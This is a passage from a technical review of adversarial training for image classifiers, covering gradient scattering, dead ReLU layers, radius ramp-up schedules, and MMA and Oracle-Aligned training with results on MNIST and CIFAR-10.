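The first term disappears as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the second remains because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst-case input from one side of the perturbation ball to the other, a distance of up to 2ε. The gradient can then change abruptly, which Liu and colleagues call gradient scattering. In the one-weight example, $L_{\theta x}$ equals ½ at θ = 0, so the second term is ε, the size of the kink.

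The inequality limits how large the jumps can be, but it does not show that they are common or come near this limit in a real network. It also assumes a smoothness that networks with ReLU units lack. ReLU, the most popular activation function, passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. A reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues objected that the theory therefore does not explain scattering in such networks. An appendix extends the bound to ReLU by adding constants for the jumps that the clean loss already has. The 2ε term remains, but the extended bound does not show which source of jumps matters more.

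A second theorem concerns stochastic gradient descent with unbiased, bounded noise and a constant learning rate that is lower for longer runs. On a smooth clean loss, the gradient tends to zero under these conditions. On the adversarial loss, Liu and colleagues can only limit how often it is large. In a long enough run, they state, the gradient exceeds $\gamma\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ with a probability below

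$$\frac{4}{\gamma^2-2\gamma+4}\qquad\text{for }\gamma\ge 2.$$

The last step of the proof seems to contain an algebra slip. Rearranging the preceding inequality gives 4/(γ − 2)², which is informative only for γ above 4. At γ = 10 this expression gives 6.3%, compared with 4.8% for the proof's version, so the slip matters little for the argument.

More importantly, this is an upper limit. The theorem shows only that the usual guarantee of convergence no longer holds, and it takes measurements to tell whether gradients actually stay large. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call the gradients "non-vanishing", and one reviewer took the paper to contain a proof that adversarial training can fail to converge.

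### Dead layers

A ReLU unit is dead if its input is negative for every training image, so it always outputs zero. Adversarial training indirectly favours dead units, because an attacker cannot change an output that does not depend on the image.

A few dead units do little harm, but a whole dead layer makes the network a constant classifier, as described for MNIST. Training cannot repair this, because no gradient passes back through a dead unit and the layers before it stop learning. (Inactive neurons are also a problem in certified training with interval bounds.)

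Liu and colleagues report that when a whole layer dies, the network is usually narrow and the radius large. Width matters because every unit in the layer has to die. If each unit died independently with probability one half, a layer of 4 units would die in 6% of runs and a layer of 32 in about one run in four billion. Real units do not die independently, but wide layers are still less likely to die.

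On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, narrow versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, failed to converge with fixed-radius training but reached competitive accuracy with a ramp-up. These versions had 8 and 4 filters in the first layer, compared with 32 in the standard version.

The narrow LeNets had enough capacity to do reasonably well at a radius of 0.4, but fixed-radius training did not find the weights. The collapse of small networks under PGD training is therefore weaker evidence for the conclusion Mądry and colleagues drew from it, that robustness needs more capacity. Liu and colleagues add that other researchers have obtained small robust networks by pruning large ones, which also suggests that small networks can have enough capacity. However, Liu and colleagues compared widths only at the learning rate that worked best for fixed-radius training, and a different rate might have kept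 some of the narrow networks from collapsing.

### What happens in trained networks

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the size of the gradient at the start and end of training. At the start, the gradient was smaller at larger radii. Over the last 2,000 weight updates, it was close to zero for clean training and grew with the radius, so at large radii the weights were still fluctuating when training ended. MNIST networks showed the same pattern over their first and last 500 updates.

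The one-weight example shows both effects. At a weight of zero, the slope towards the solution is 0.5 without an attack and 0.2 at a radius of 0.6. Once the minimum is at the kink, the slope no longer falls to zero as the weight approaches it.

Small early gradients cannot fully explain why MNIST training stalls. Liu and colleagues trained their MNIST networks with Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so gradients that were only smaller would lead to almost the same steps. Adam would slow down if the gradients pointed in different directions from batch to batch. Scattering could cause this, but Liu and colleagues did not measure it.

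Shaeiri and colleagues concluded instead that training had converged to a local equilibrium by the end, based on plots of the change in adversarial loss and the distance the weights moved from one epoch to the next. The two findings are compatible, because weights that bounce around within a small region can have a steady average loss and a large gradient at each step.

A large initial radius evidently does not slow every kind of training on adversarial images. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) reports that a larger radius tended to speed up convergence at the beginning, and proposes a schedule that shrinks the radius during training. However, it uses adversarial images to improve the performance of vision transformers, rather than to make them robust at a large radius.

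Liu and colleagues next measured how sharp the minima are using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most curved direction. They estimated the top 20 eigenvalues for each network and found that these rose with the radius on both datasets. A larger overall loss could have produced the same pattern, so they also compared the average loss at random weights. On CIFAR-10, it was 2.303 without an attack and 2.307 at 8/255, a difference far too small to explain the larger eigenvalues.

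The sharper the loss, the lower the largest safe learning rate. On a quadratic bowl with curvature λ, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2/λ. A rate that works at a small radius may therefore be too high at a large one. Whether sharp minima also generalize worse is disputed. Liu and colleagues cite work that sharpens the minima of ReLU networks by rescaling their weights and argues that sharp minima can generalize just as well.

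To test whether abrupt changes in the attack cause the curvature, they moved the weights of a trained network a short distance in two opposite directions and ran PGD at both points. They then compared the two perturbations of each image.

- Along a random direction, the perturbations stayed very similar and robust accuracy did not change.
- Along the most curved direction, the perturbations became much less similar and robust accuracy dropped sharply.

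This is expected under gradient scattering, since the attack changes most where the loss is most curved. But it does not establish which is the cause and which is the effect, because moving the weights along that direction also damages the network, and a damaged network may have different weak points.

After clean training, or at small radii, Liu and colleagues could find a curved, low-loss path between the weights of two separately trained networks. At larger radii, even the best paths they found crossed regions of higher loss. Shaeiri and colleagues found a low-loss line from weights trained at 0.3 to weights trained at 0.4, but this doesn't contradict Liu's result because the second network was trained starting from the first. If isolated minima are typical at large radii, where training begins matters more, and a ramp-up is a way to choose that region.

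These CIFAR-10 measurements show a trend, but they only cover radii up to the usual 8/255. They leave the loss landscape unmeasured at 16/255 and above, where training on CIFAR-10 starts to stall.

### Two ramp-up schedules and the learning rate

Liu and colleagues tested two schedules that start at zero and have no clean warm-up. With d for the epoch, D for the length of the training period and ε* for the target radius,

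$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}(d)=\min\!\Big(\varepsilon^{*},\ \varepsilon_{\max}\frac{d}{D}\Big),\qquad \varepsilon_{\cos}(d)=\min\!\Big(\varepsilon^{*},\ \frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{2}\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)\Big).$$

In both the linear and cosine schedules, $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is above the target, so the radius reaches the target before the end of the period and then stays there. On MNIST, with a target of 0.4 and a period of 100 epochs, the linear schedule has an $\varepsilon_{\max}$ of 0.8 and reaches the target around epoch 50, while the cosine schedule has an $\varepsilon_{\max}$ of 0.6 and reaches it around epoch 61. On CIFAR-10, where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is 16/255 and the target is 8/255, both schedules reach the target halfway through. These ramp-ups are much slower than a warm-up of a few epochs.

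In their main MNIST experiment, Liu and colleagues trained LeNet at a target radius of 0.4 with a range of constant learning rates. Fixed-radius training did best at a rate of 0.0001. Both radius warm-up schedules gave lower error than a fixed radius and worked over a wider range of learning rates. They sped up training at low rates and kept it from diverging at high rates.

If steps are too large early in training, as the sharpness measurements suggest, a simpler remedy may be to ramp up the learning rate and leave the radius fixed. Liu and colleagues tried this by raising the rate from zero over the first 10 epochs, with five runs for each final rate.

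| Final learning rate | Result with a fixed radius of 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Converged, but did worse than the best ramp-up of the radius |
| 0.0003 | Varied widely between runs, with some failures to converge |
| 0.001 | Varied widely between runs, with some failures to converge |

So smaller early steps were not an adequate substitute for a smaller early radius. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the learning rate grew for 10 epochs and the radius for 50 or more. A longer learning-rate warm-up might have done better, although it would not remove the kinks at the full radius.

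On MNIST, the schedules improved the final network only modestly. They helped more by making training work at learning rates and network widths where a fixed radius fails.

*Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) uses a simpler form of the idea. It trains on all images with half the standard radius in the first epochs, then gives each image its own radius, in some cases larger than the standard one. It justifies the smaller starting radius by citing the small early gradients that Liu and colleagues measured.

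### How much of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from ensembling

Liu and colleagues combined the schedules with ensembling in a method they call periodic adversarial scheduling. On CIFAR-10, they split 200 epochs into periods of 100, 50 and 50, and reset both the learning rate and the radius at the start of each new period. They saved the network at the end of each period and averaged the three networks in an ensemble.

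Their results include ensembles trained at a fixed radius and single networks trained with a schedule, so the effects of ensembling and scheduling can be separated. In the table below, robust accuracy is the lower of the accuracies against two 100-step versions of AutoPGD at 8/255. VGG is an older type of convolutional network.

| Network and radius in training | Clean accuracy, one network | Robust accuracy, one network | Clean accuracy, three networks | Robust accuracy, three networks |
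|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, fixed | 71.8% | 41.4% | 71.7% | 43.4% |
| VGG, cosine | 74.9% | 41.1% | 76.1% | 44.2% |
| VGG, linear | 76.4% | 41.6% | 78.1% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-18, fixed | 81.4% | 42.7% | 79.0% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-18, cosine | 81.6% | 43.8% | 80.1% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18, linear | 81.5% | 44.3% | 79.7% | 49.3% |

For ResNet-18, the full method with a linear schedule gains 6.6 points of robust accuracy over a single fixed-radius network. An ensemble trained at a fixed radius gains 6.3 points, so the schedule adds 0.3. Without an ensemble, the linear schedule gains 1.6 points, which is small but well outside the spread between repeated runs.

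For VGG, the schedule makes almost no difference to the robust accuracy of a single network and adds about one point to that of the ensemble. It raises clean accuracy by 4.7 points for a single network and 6.5 for an ensemble, the largest effect of a schedule in the table. The theory about stalled optimization does not obviously explain why this effect appears in clean accuracy alone.

Liu and colleagues write that the schedules beat a fixed radius in all cases, but there is one exception. Under the stronger attack, the single VGG network with a cosine schedule has slightly lower robust accuracy than the one with a fixed radius. One reviewer considered gains of 1–2% too small to support the claim that the method can "effectively overcome these challenges", and another asked how it performs without the ensemble.

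Some of the gain credited to ensembling may come from the restarts. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, trained a similar network for 200 epochs and lowered the learning rate at the same epochs, 100 and 150. The loss on attacked test images was generally lowest around epoch 101, before overfitting set in. Liu and colleagues report results for single networks at epoch 200, when those networks had probably overfitted, whereas the ensemble combines networks from shorter periods. The schedule's 1.6-point gain for a single ResNet-18 could have a similar cause, because the ramp-up halves the time spent at the full radius. Measuring the robust accuracy of each ensemble member, and of single networks stopped early, would settle both questions.

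CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 is a weak test of the theory because fixed-radius training works there, so there is no stall for a schedule to prevent.

### Does the learning rate matter at 0.4?

Shaeiri and colleagues concluded from their failed MNIST runs at a radius of 0.4 that the optimizer and learning rate play no major role, but Liu and colleagues found that fixed-radius training at the same radius was very sensitive to the learning rate.

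The different ranges of learning rates they tested largely explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues got their best results with Adam at a rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the lowest rate Shaeiri and colleagues tried. At 0.001, some of Liu and colleagues' runs also failed to converge, even when they raised the rate gradually. The failures with Adam in the earlier paper are therefore roughly what one would expect from the later paper's results.

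The failures with plain gradient descent are harder to explain, because Liu and colleagues report no MNIST runs with that optimizer. Plain gradient descent does not rescale small gradients as Adam does, so at a low rate it may simply have been too slow to leave the starting region in 30 epochs. The experiments differ in other ways as well:

| Setting at radius 0.4 | Shaeiri and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
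|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 30 epochs | 100 epochs |
| Attack steps in training | 20 steps of 0.05 | 50 steps of 0.01 |
| Standard rate for Adam | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Fixed-radius training | Failed | Worked |

The most direct test would be to train Shaeiri and colleagues' network for 100 epochs using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. Until someone does, the learning rate is only the most likely explanation.

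In both papers, training first at smaller radii made higher learning rates usable, although their conclusions suggest less agreement. Shaeiri and colleagues found that a learning rate of 0.001 failed from random weights but worked when they restarted from weights trained at a radius of 0.3. Liu and colleagues found that a ramp-up also allows higher learning rates.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues remark that tuning the learning rate does not make adversarial training easier to optimize. Their results fit a narrower version of this claim. The learning rate determines whether fixed-radius training at 0.4 works at all, but no rate they tried made it as good as training with a schedule.

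### Attacker and trainer taking turns

Another explanation for non-convergence comes from game theory. In each round of adversarial training, the attacker moves and the trainer replies, and players who always choose the best reply to the last move can cycle through the same moves without converging.

In the one-weight example, suppose the radius is 1.2 and θ is negative, so the attacker sets the input to −0.2. If the trainer treats that input as given, the best reply is a large positive θ. The attacker then switches to 2.2, the best reply becomes a large negative θ, and the cycle repeats. It never reaches θ = 0, the solution to the min-max problem. At a radius of 0.6, the attacker chooses between 0.4 and 1.6. The best reply to both is a negative θ, so there is no cycle.

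Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, extend this to linear classifiers with many features. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Given the class, the features are independent and feature i has mean $y\mu_i$. The trainer minimizes a hinge loss, which is zero for examples classified correctly with room to spare, plus a penalty on large weights. The worst attack shifts every feature against its weight by the full radius:

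$$\delta_i = -\,y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i).$$

Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the attacker can then push its mean to or past zero. Take a feature with a mean of 0.1 in the positive class and a radius of 0.3. If the feature's weight is positive, the attack moves the mean to −0.2, and the trainer's best response is a negative or zero weight. If the new weight is negative, the next attack moves the mean to 0.4, and the trainer makes the weight positive again.

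They prove that the weights never settle under the following conditions:

- the radius is more than twice the mean of each non-robust feature;
- the variances of these features are bounded;
- there are enough non-robust features, and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

The game does have equilibria, all with the same robust classifier, which gives non-robust features no weight. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts those features just far enough to bring their means to zero, which is less than the radius allows but leaves the trainer nothing to learn from them. A trainer can reach a robust classifier by putting the formula for the worst attack into the loss and minimizing the result directly, so that the attack changes along with the weights. The failure therefore comes from alternating between attacker and trainer, not from the min-max problem itself. On artificial data, the alternating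 method classified every clean example correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero, while the direct method kept most of the classifier's weight on the robust feature.

The theorem has limited relevance to ordinary adversarial training because it assumes that the trainer finds the best possible weights before the attacker moves again. In the procedure of Mądry and colleagues, the trainer takes only one small step between attacks. Balcan and colleagues acknowledged the assumption and tested its effect with a linear classifier for two MNIST digits. With one gradient step per attack, the alternating method was about as robust as the direct one. Its robust accuracy fell sharply with two steps and further with more.

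Cycling is a risk when the weights move far between attacks. Reusing an attack for several updates can cause this, as can a high learning rate, which may partly explain why high rates fail at large radii.

The game gives only limited support to ramp-up schedules. The same features are non-robust at the target radius regardless of the schedule, so a trainer who always played the best response would end up in the same cycle. If the trainer takes small steps instead, gradually increasing the radius could help by making features non-robust a few at a time, so that the network can stop relying on the weakest ones first. Balcan and colleagues did not test this.

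### When adversarial training leaves the path of clean training

Xing and colleagues start with linear regression on n examples with d features, under an $\ell_2$ attack. They find that adversarial training begins to behave differently from clean training at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The weights follow nearly the same path with and without an attack when the radius is far below this value, but the paths separate when it is far above. If d is also large relative to n, the best weights under attack shrink to zero, the regression counterpart of a constant classifier, and training fluctuates around zero without making progress.

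Comparing whole training paths is impractical for deep networks, so the critical radius is defined as the largest radius at which the adversarial loss on training images is no higher than the loss of a cleanly trained network on clean test images. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that clean test loss is 0.184. The adversarial training loss is 0.180 at a radius of 0.5/255 and 0.215 at 1/255, so the critical radius is about 0.5/255.

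| Dataset | Estimated critical radius | Usual training radius |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0/255 | 8/255 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 4.9/255 | 8/255 |
| MNIST | 48/255 (0.19) | 0.3 |

On all four datasets, the usual radius is larger than the critical one, by a factor of 16 on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on MNIST. Training still works at these radii, so the critical radius does not mark the point of failure. Xing and colleagues present it as a diagnostic, not as a rule for choosing a radius. The critical radius also depends on the amount of training data. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of 50,000, it rises to 3.3/255, mainly because a network trained on less data has a higher clean test loss, which makes the benchmark easier to meet. The rise therefore does not show that less data makes adversarial training easier.

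Their loss maps are more useful for judging schedules. They plotted the clean loss on a plane through the weights of a cleanly trained and an adversarially trained network. At a radius of 0.5/255, both networks lay in the same low-loss basin. At 2/255 and 8/255, the adversarially trained network had moved out of it.

Many schedules open with a clean phase, which leads the weights into a basin that they must leave if the target is 8/255 or more. This is consistent with the MNIST experiments of Shaeiri and colleagues, where clean weights failed as a starting point. A long clean warm-up could do harm by taking the weights further in the wrong direction, although neither group tested this. The schedules of Liu and colleagues increase the radius from the first epoch, so their results support the ramp-up but don't show whether a clean phase before it would help.

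## Small colour images at radii of 16/255 and 24/255

Liu and colleagues measured the CIFAR-10 loss landscape only up to 8/255. The experiments in *MMA Training* go up to 32/255, and some runs collapse. The paper also gives its own explanation of why a large radius can do harm, based on each image's margin, the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image.

### Margins above and below the training radius

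Let L(δ) be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, after the attacker adds δ to the image. L is negative while the network is right and zero at the decision boundary, so the margin is the size of the smallest δ at which L reaches zero. Adversarial training tries to lower the worst value within the radius,

$$\rho=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\delta).$$

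After a successful update, the attacker must move the image at least as far as before to bring L up to the old value of ρ. If the radius is smaller than the margin, ρ is negative and the attacker reaches this level before the boundary, so the distance to the level is a lower bound on the margin, and training raises that bound. If the radius is larger than the margin, the level lies beyond the boundary, so training raises an upper bound, but the margin may stay the same or shrink.

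Suppose an image has a margin of 10/255 and L = s − 10 for an attack of size s/255. The table compares this starting point with two states that an update might produce.

| Network's loss on the image | Margin | Worst L within 6/255 | Worst L within 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update, s − 10 | 10/255 | −4 | 6 |
| Flatter, s/2 − 3 | 6/255 | 0 | 5 |
| Constant classifier with equal scores, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

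At a radius of 16/255, both changes lower the worst loss, although one shrinks the margin and the other removes it. At 6/255, both raise the worst loss, so training moves away from them. Collapse therefore lowers the worst loss for this image only at the larger of the two radii.

At the smaller radius, an update that lowers the worst loss within 6/255 can still shrink the margin, though not to 6/255 or below. For example, a change to L = 2s − 17 lowers that loss from −4 to −5 but cuts the margin to 8.5/255.

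The theorem also applies to only one image at a time, whereas gradient descent lowers the average loss over many. And it does not predict the radius at which collapse begins. Early in training, nearly all margins are close to zero, so even a radius of 8/255 exceeds them, yet training at 8/255 works.

The paper tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images during a fixed-radius run with an $\ell_2$ radius of 2.5. Some margins grew beyond 2.5 while others stayed near zero. At the end, 37.8% were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% for the paper's own method. Much of this gap probably comes from a difference in clean accuracy, because a misclassified image has a margin of zero. The fixed-radius network misclassified 35% of clean test images, compared with 18% for the paper's method.

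### Fixed and growing radii up to 32/255

If a radius above the margin is the problem, starting with a smaller one should help. The paper tests this with the same 50-epoch linear ramp-up as on MNIST, which it calls PGDLS (PGD with linear scaling). The ramp-up takes a little over a third of the run, which lasts about 142 epochs. Every attack has 10 steps regardless of the radius, so the ramp-up requires as much compute as fixed-radius training.

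The network is a WideResNet, a residual network with extra filters in each layer. The robust accuracies below again include transfer attacks. The evaluation runs 320 PGD attacks on each image, each with 100 steps. Of these attacks, 10 are computed on the network itself and 310 on 31 other networks.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 | Robust accuracy at 24/255 |
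|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| Ramp-up to 8/255 | 85.6% | 46.2% | 12.2% | 1.5% |
| Fixed at 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| Ramp-up to 16/255 | 70.7% | 47.0% | 21.7% | 6.5% |
| Fixed at 20/255 | 61.1% | 43.1% | 24.6% | 9.1% |
| Ramp-up to 20/255 | 65.8% | 44.4% | 22.5% | 7.8% |
| Fixed at 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Ramp-up to 24/255 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
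| Fixed at 28/255 or 32/255 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Ramp-up to 28/255 | 50.1% | 34.6% | 22.8% | 11.5% |
| Ramp-up to 32/255 | 38.8% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 12.9% |

Fixed-radius training works at 20/255 but collapses at 24/255, whereas training with the ramp-up produces a working network at every target radius. The ramp-up makes little difference at 8/255 and 16/255. At a target of 20/255, it raises clean accuracy by 4.7 points and lowers robust accuracy, measured at 16/255, by about two points. As on MNIST, the ramp-up gives a large benefit only where fixed-radius training fails.

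A lower learning rate might also have prevented the collapse at 24/255. The paper tested rates from 0.03 to 0.6 in early experiments and then used a starting rate of 0.3 at every radius. But training can work at this radius with a rate of 0.3. The ramp-up reaches 24/255 after roughly 17,600 weight updates, some 2,400 before the first cut in the rate, and training does not collapse. The outcome depends on the state of the weights when training at the full radius and high rate begins.

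It is less clear whether the margin argument explains why the ramp-up helps. After the ramp-up to 24/255, the median test image has a margin just under 4/255, and more than 90% of margins are below the target radius. Training images may have larger margins, but the radius is very unlikely to have stayed below most of them as it grew. A small initial radius should also help under other explanations, such as the small early gradients that Liu and colleagues measured.

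### Robustness at 24/255 or an escape from collapse

Measured by robust accuracy at each network's target radius, the ramp-up gave no benefit. The network ramped up to 24/255 has 9.66%, compared with 9.69% for the collapsed network and the 10% that a perfectly constant classifier would have. The networks ramped up to 28/255 and 32/255 have 7.6% and 6.9%.

The network ramped up to 24/255 is far more accurate than a constant classifier at smaller radii. But the network trained at a fixed 20/255 is more accurate still on clean images and at 8/255 and 16/255. The two are level at 20/255, and the ramped network leads by only 0.6 points at 24/255. So the ramp-up prevents training at 24/255 from collapsing, but the result is roughly what a slightly smaller fixed radius gives without a ramp-up.

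Only the networks ramped up to 28/255 and 32/255 beat chance at 24/255, by 1.5 and 2.9 points. Training beyond the test radius helps a little here, as it did on MNIST, but these networks misclassify at least half of the clean images. With PGD as the only attack, the 32/255 network had a robust accuracy of 18.1% at 24/255, and adding the transfer attacks lowered that by five points. An attack such as Square Attack, which the paper did not run, might remove the remaining lead over chance.

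*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports distances between classes that are large enough for a radius of 24/255, so overlap between the classes cannot explain these low scores. However, a radius that keeps the classes separate is not necessarily a good choice for training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), overall accuracy was best at a training radius less than a fifth of the one based on class separation.

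### A separate radius for each image

A ramp-up applies one radius to all images, however much their margins differ. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the main proposal of *MMA Training*, sets the radius of each attack to the image's current margin. For each batch, it proceeds as follows:

1. Separate the images that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.
2. Train on the misclassified images without attacking them.
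3. Attack each correctly classified image with 10 PGD steps, starting from the margin estimated in the previous epoch.
4. Search along the direction of that attack in 10 halving steps for the point where the network's answer changes. The distance to this point is the new estimate of the margin.
5. Train on the boundary point if the margin is below a chosen cap, and also on the clean image.

This includes an automatic warm-up. At the start, the network misclassifies most images, so it trains mainly on clean images. The attack on each image then grows with that image's margin, at a pace that differs between images.

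Most of the extra computation comes from the search in step 4. Each halving step evaluates the network once without computing a gradient, so the search takes less computation than the 10-step attack before it. Fixed-radius training and PGDLS need no search, but they attack every image, including the misclassified ones.

| Cap on the margin | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 | Robust accuracy at 24/255 |
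|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12/255 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| 20/255 | 86.6% | 46.9% | 16.6% | 3.3% |
| 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |

MMA training does not collapse even with a cap of 32/255, and raising the cap from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by only four points. The network with the highest cap is 26 points more accurate on clean images than the one trained with a ramp-up to 24/255, and six points more accurate at 8/255. It is about five points less accurate at both 16/255 and 24/255. It is the better network for most purposes, but it doesn't solve the problem of robustness at large radii.

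The robust accuracies for MMA training also depend heavily on the attack. The network with a cap of 32/255 scored 30.0% at 16/255 and 16.7% at 24/255 when PGD was run on the network itself. The score at 16/255 was well above that of every ramped network. Transfer attacks cut these figures to 18.9% and 4.8%. The paper argues that gradient masking is not responsible, because a gradient-free attack found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. However, that check covered 100 images at 8/255, where the transfer attacks lowered accuracy by only three points. The gap at 16/255 is 11 points, which strongly suggests that PGD misses many adversarial examples there. A better attack could lower the 18.9% too.

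On MNIST, choosing a radius for each image had no advantage over a ramp-up. Two MMA networks reached 85.2% and 84.8% at a radius of 0.4, compared with 87.3% for the ramp-up to 0.45.

### When the original label no longer fits

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) also sets a radius for each image. It assigned small radii to visually confusing images and large radii to images that clearly belonged to one class. This suggests a difficulty with any fixed target radius, because the change needed to make an image look like something else varies from image to image. The paper shows examples for which it considers a constant label infeasible even within 8/255.

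For Addepalli and colleagues, the main obstacle at 16/255 is that a perturbation can change the label a person would give the image. They call this the "Oracle" label and distinguish images within the radius that keep it from those that do not. In their examples, high-contrast images keep their label at large radii, while low-contrast images lose it at smaller ones.

The type of attack also matters. In a simple model with one strong feature and many weak ones, an ordinary classifier can rely on the sum of the weak features, which an attacker can reverse without changing what a person would notice. A robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature, so an attacker can fool it only by changing a feature that people also use. Gradient attacks on robust networks therefore tend to produce images that resemble another class. As the network becomes more robust, adversarial training more often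 requires it to keep a label that no longer fits the image.

Evidence from human subjects partly supports the objection. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), 40 people labeled MNIST digits, including some altered to change the true digit without changing a network's answer. When the alterations did change people's answers, one highly robust classifier agreed with people 38% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline. Training for too much robustness can thus make a network ignore changes that turn one digit into another.

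On CIFAR-10, researchers disagree about where the trouble starts:

- *ZeroGrad* (2021) describes 16/255 as apparently invalid for the dataset because such changes can completely alter the label.
- *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people, too, failed on much of the adversarial data that its best network misclassified. That network had reached 73.71% under AutoAttack at the usual radius of 8/255.
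- In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers recognized over 80% of perturbed images as altered at 8/255, which casts doubt on the common view that such changes are imperceptible.

Together, the results suggest that some labels are already doubtful at 8/255, but the evidence is limited. The second result comes from images selected because an exceptionally robust network failed on them, and the last concerns noticing an alteration, which is different from misreading the picture. The problem should be worse at 24/255, where robust accuracy partly reflects how well the network ignores real changes.

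### Oracle-Aligned adversarial training

Addepalli and colleagues respond by relaxing the requirement that the label stay constant. Their method, Oracle-Aligned adversarial training, combines the radius schedule described earlier with TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). AWP seeks flatter minima by shifting the weights in a direction that increases the loss before computing each update. With a target of 16/255 and 110 epochs, the radius stays at 4/255 until about epoch 27, passes 8/255 at epoch 55 and 12/255 at about epoch 82, and reaches the target only in the last epoch.

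The schedule also determines which losses apply. At radii up to 12/255, the method assumes that no attack changes the correct label and trains in the usual way. In the last quarter of the run, it alternates between two kinds of update.

For attacks that may change the label, it first attacks the image at a reference radius at least as large as the target, then pulls the result back to the current radius. Instead of matching the clean prediction exactly, the network's output there has to match a mixture,

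$$\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(x+\hat\delta),$$

where f gives the class probabilities and $\hat\delta$ is the attack at the reference radius. The weight α falls from 1 to 0.8. If the network gives "deer" a probability of 5% on a clean picture of a frog and 60% on the heavily attacked version, the final target for "deer" is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%.

The other kind of update uses attacks meant to preserve the label. The method generates them by raising the classification loss while penalising perceptual distance from the original image, measured with the internal features of an averaged copy of the network. It then trains the network so that its output on the attacked image matches its prediction on the clean one.

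Training uses the network's own predictions in place of the Oracle's, so no person judges these images. This is reasonable only if the network is robust enough for its predictions to roughly match a person's. The growing radius therefore has a second purpose, because the network must become robust before its predictions are useful.

With ResNet-18, the method reached 80.2% clean accuracy and 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, compared with 19.2% under AutoAttack for the best AWP baseline with similar clean accuracy. With a larger network, the method reached 26.6% under AutoAttack and AWP reached 23.1%. Addepalli and colleagues prefer to measure robustness at 16/255 with gradient-free attacks, which they expect to leave the image's true label unchanged. Under two such attacks combined, ResNet-18 scored 29.6% with the method and 27.2% with AWP. The gains over AWP were larger on high-contrast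 images, as expected if the method mainly resists attacks that preserve the label.

Gradient masking is less of a concern with this method than with MMA training, because gradient attacks were stronger than gradient-free ones and PGD with 1,000 restarts did not lower accuracy below AutoAttack's figure. The method took about as long as AWP, at 7 hours 16 minutes compared with 7 hours 27 minutes on one GPU.

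### How much the schedule contributes

An ablation removes parts of the method to separate the effect of the growing radius from that of the Oracle-Aligned losses. All four versions in the table have a target radius of 16/255. The gradient attack is GAMA, a strong 100-step variant of PGD.

| Version, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Square Attack, 16/255 |
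|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, ordinary losses | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% | 31.8% |
| Growing radius, ordinary losses | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |
| Growing radius, Oracle-Aligned losses | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Same, with growth from zero | 80.3% | 50.8% | 22.6% | 30.8% |

The schedule alone adds 5.5 points of clean accuracy, nearly two thirds of the total improvement, and the new losses add the other 3.1. The schedule also adds 2.9 points at 8/255. At the target radius, however, it lowers accuracy by one point under the gradient attack and makes almost no difference under Square Attack. Repeated runs of the full method varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the schedule improved all four measures, and accuracy under the gradient attack at 16/255 rose from 10.0% to 11.3%.

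Fixed-radius training did not collapse here, so the schedule must help in some way other than preventing collapse. It may help by training on weaker attacks, since its average radius over the run is about 8.5/255 and less demanding training usually improves clean accuracy. Training with AWP at a fixed radius of 10/255 did not give the same result. It reached 80.3% clean accuracy but only 19.2% under the gradient attack at 16/255. That baseline also uses different losses and a different attack, so a fair comparison would use a fixed radius of about 10/255 and keep the rest of the scheduled method unchanged.

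The learning rate may also contribute. It follows a cosine curve and has fallen to about 15% of its peak by the time the radius passes 12/255. Training therefore takes its smallest steps when the attacks are largest, which should help if large radii make the loss sharper.

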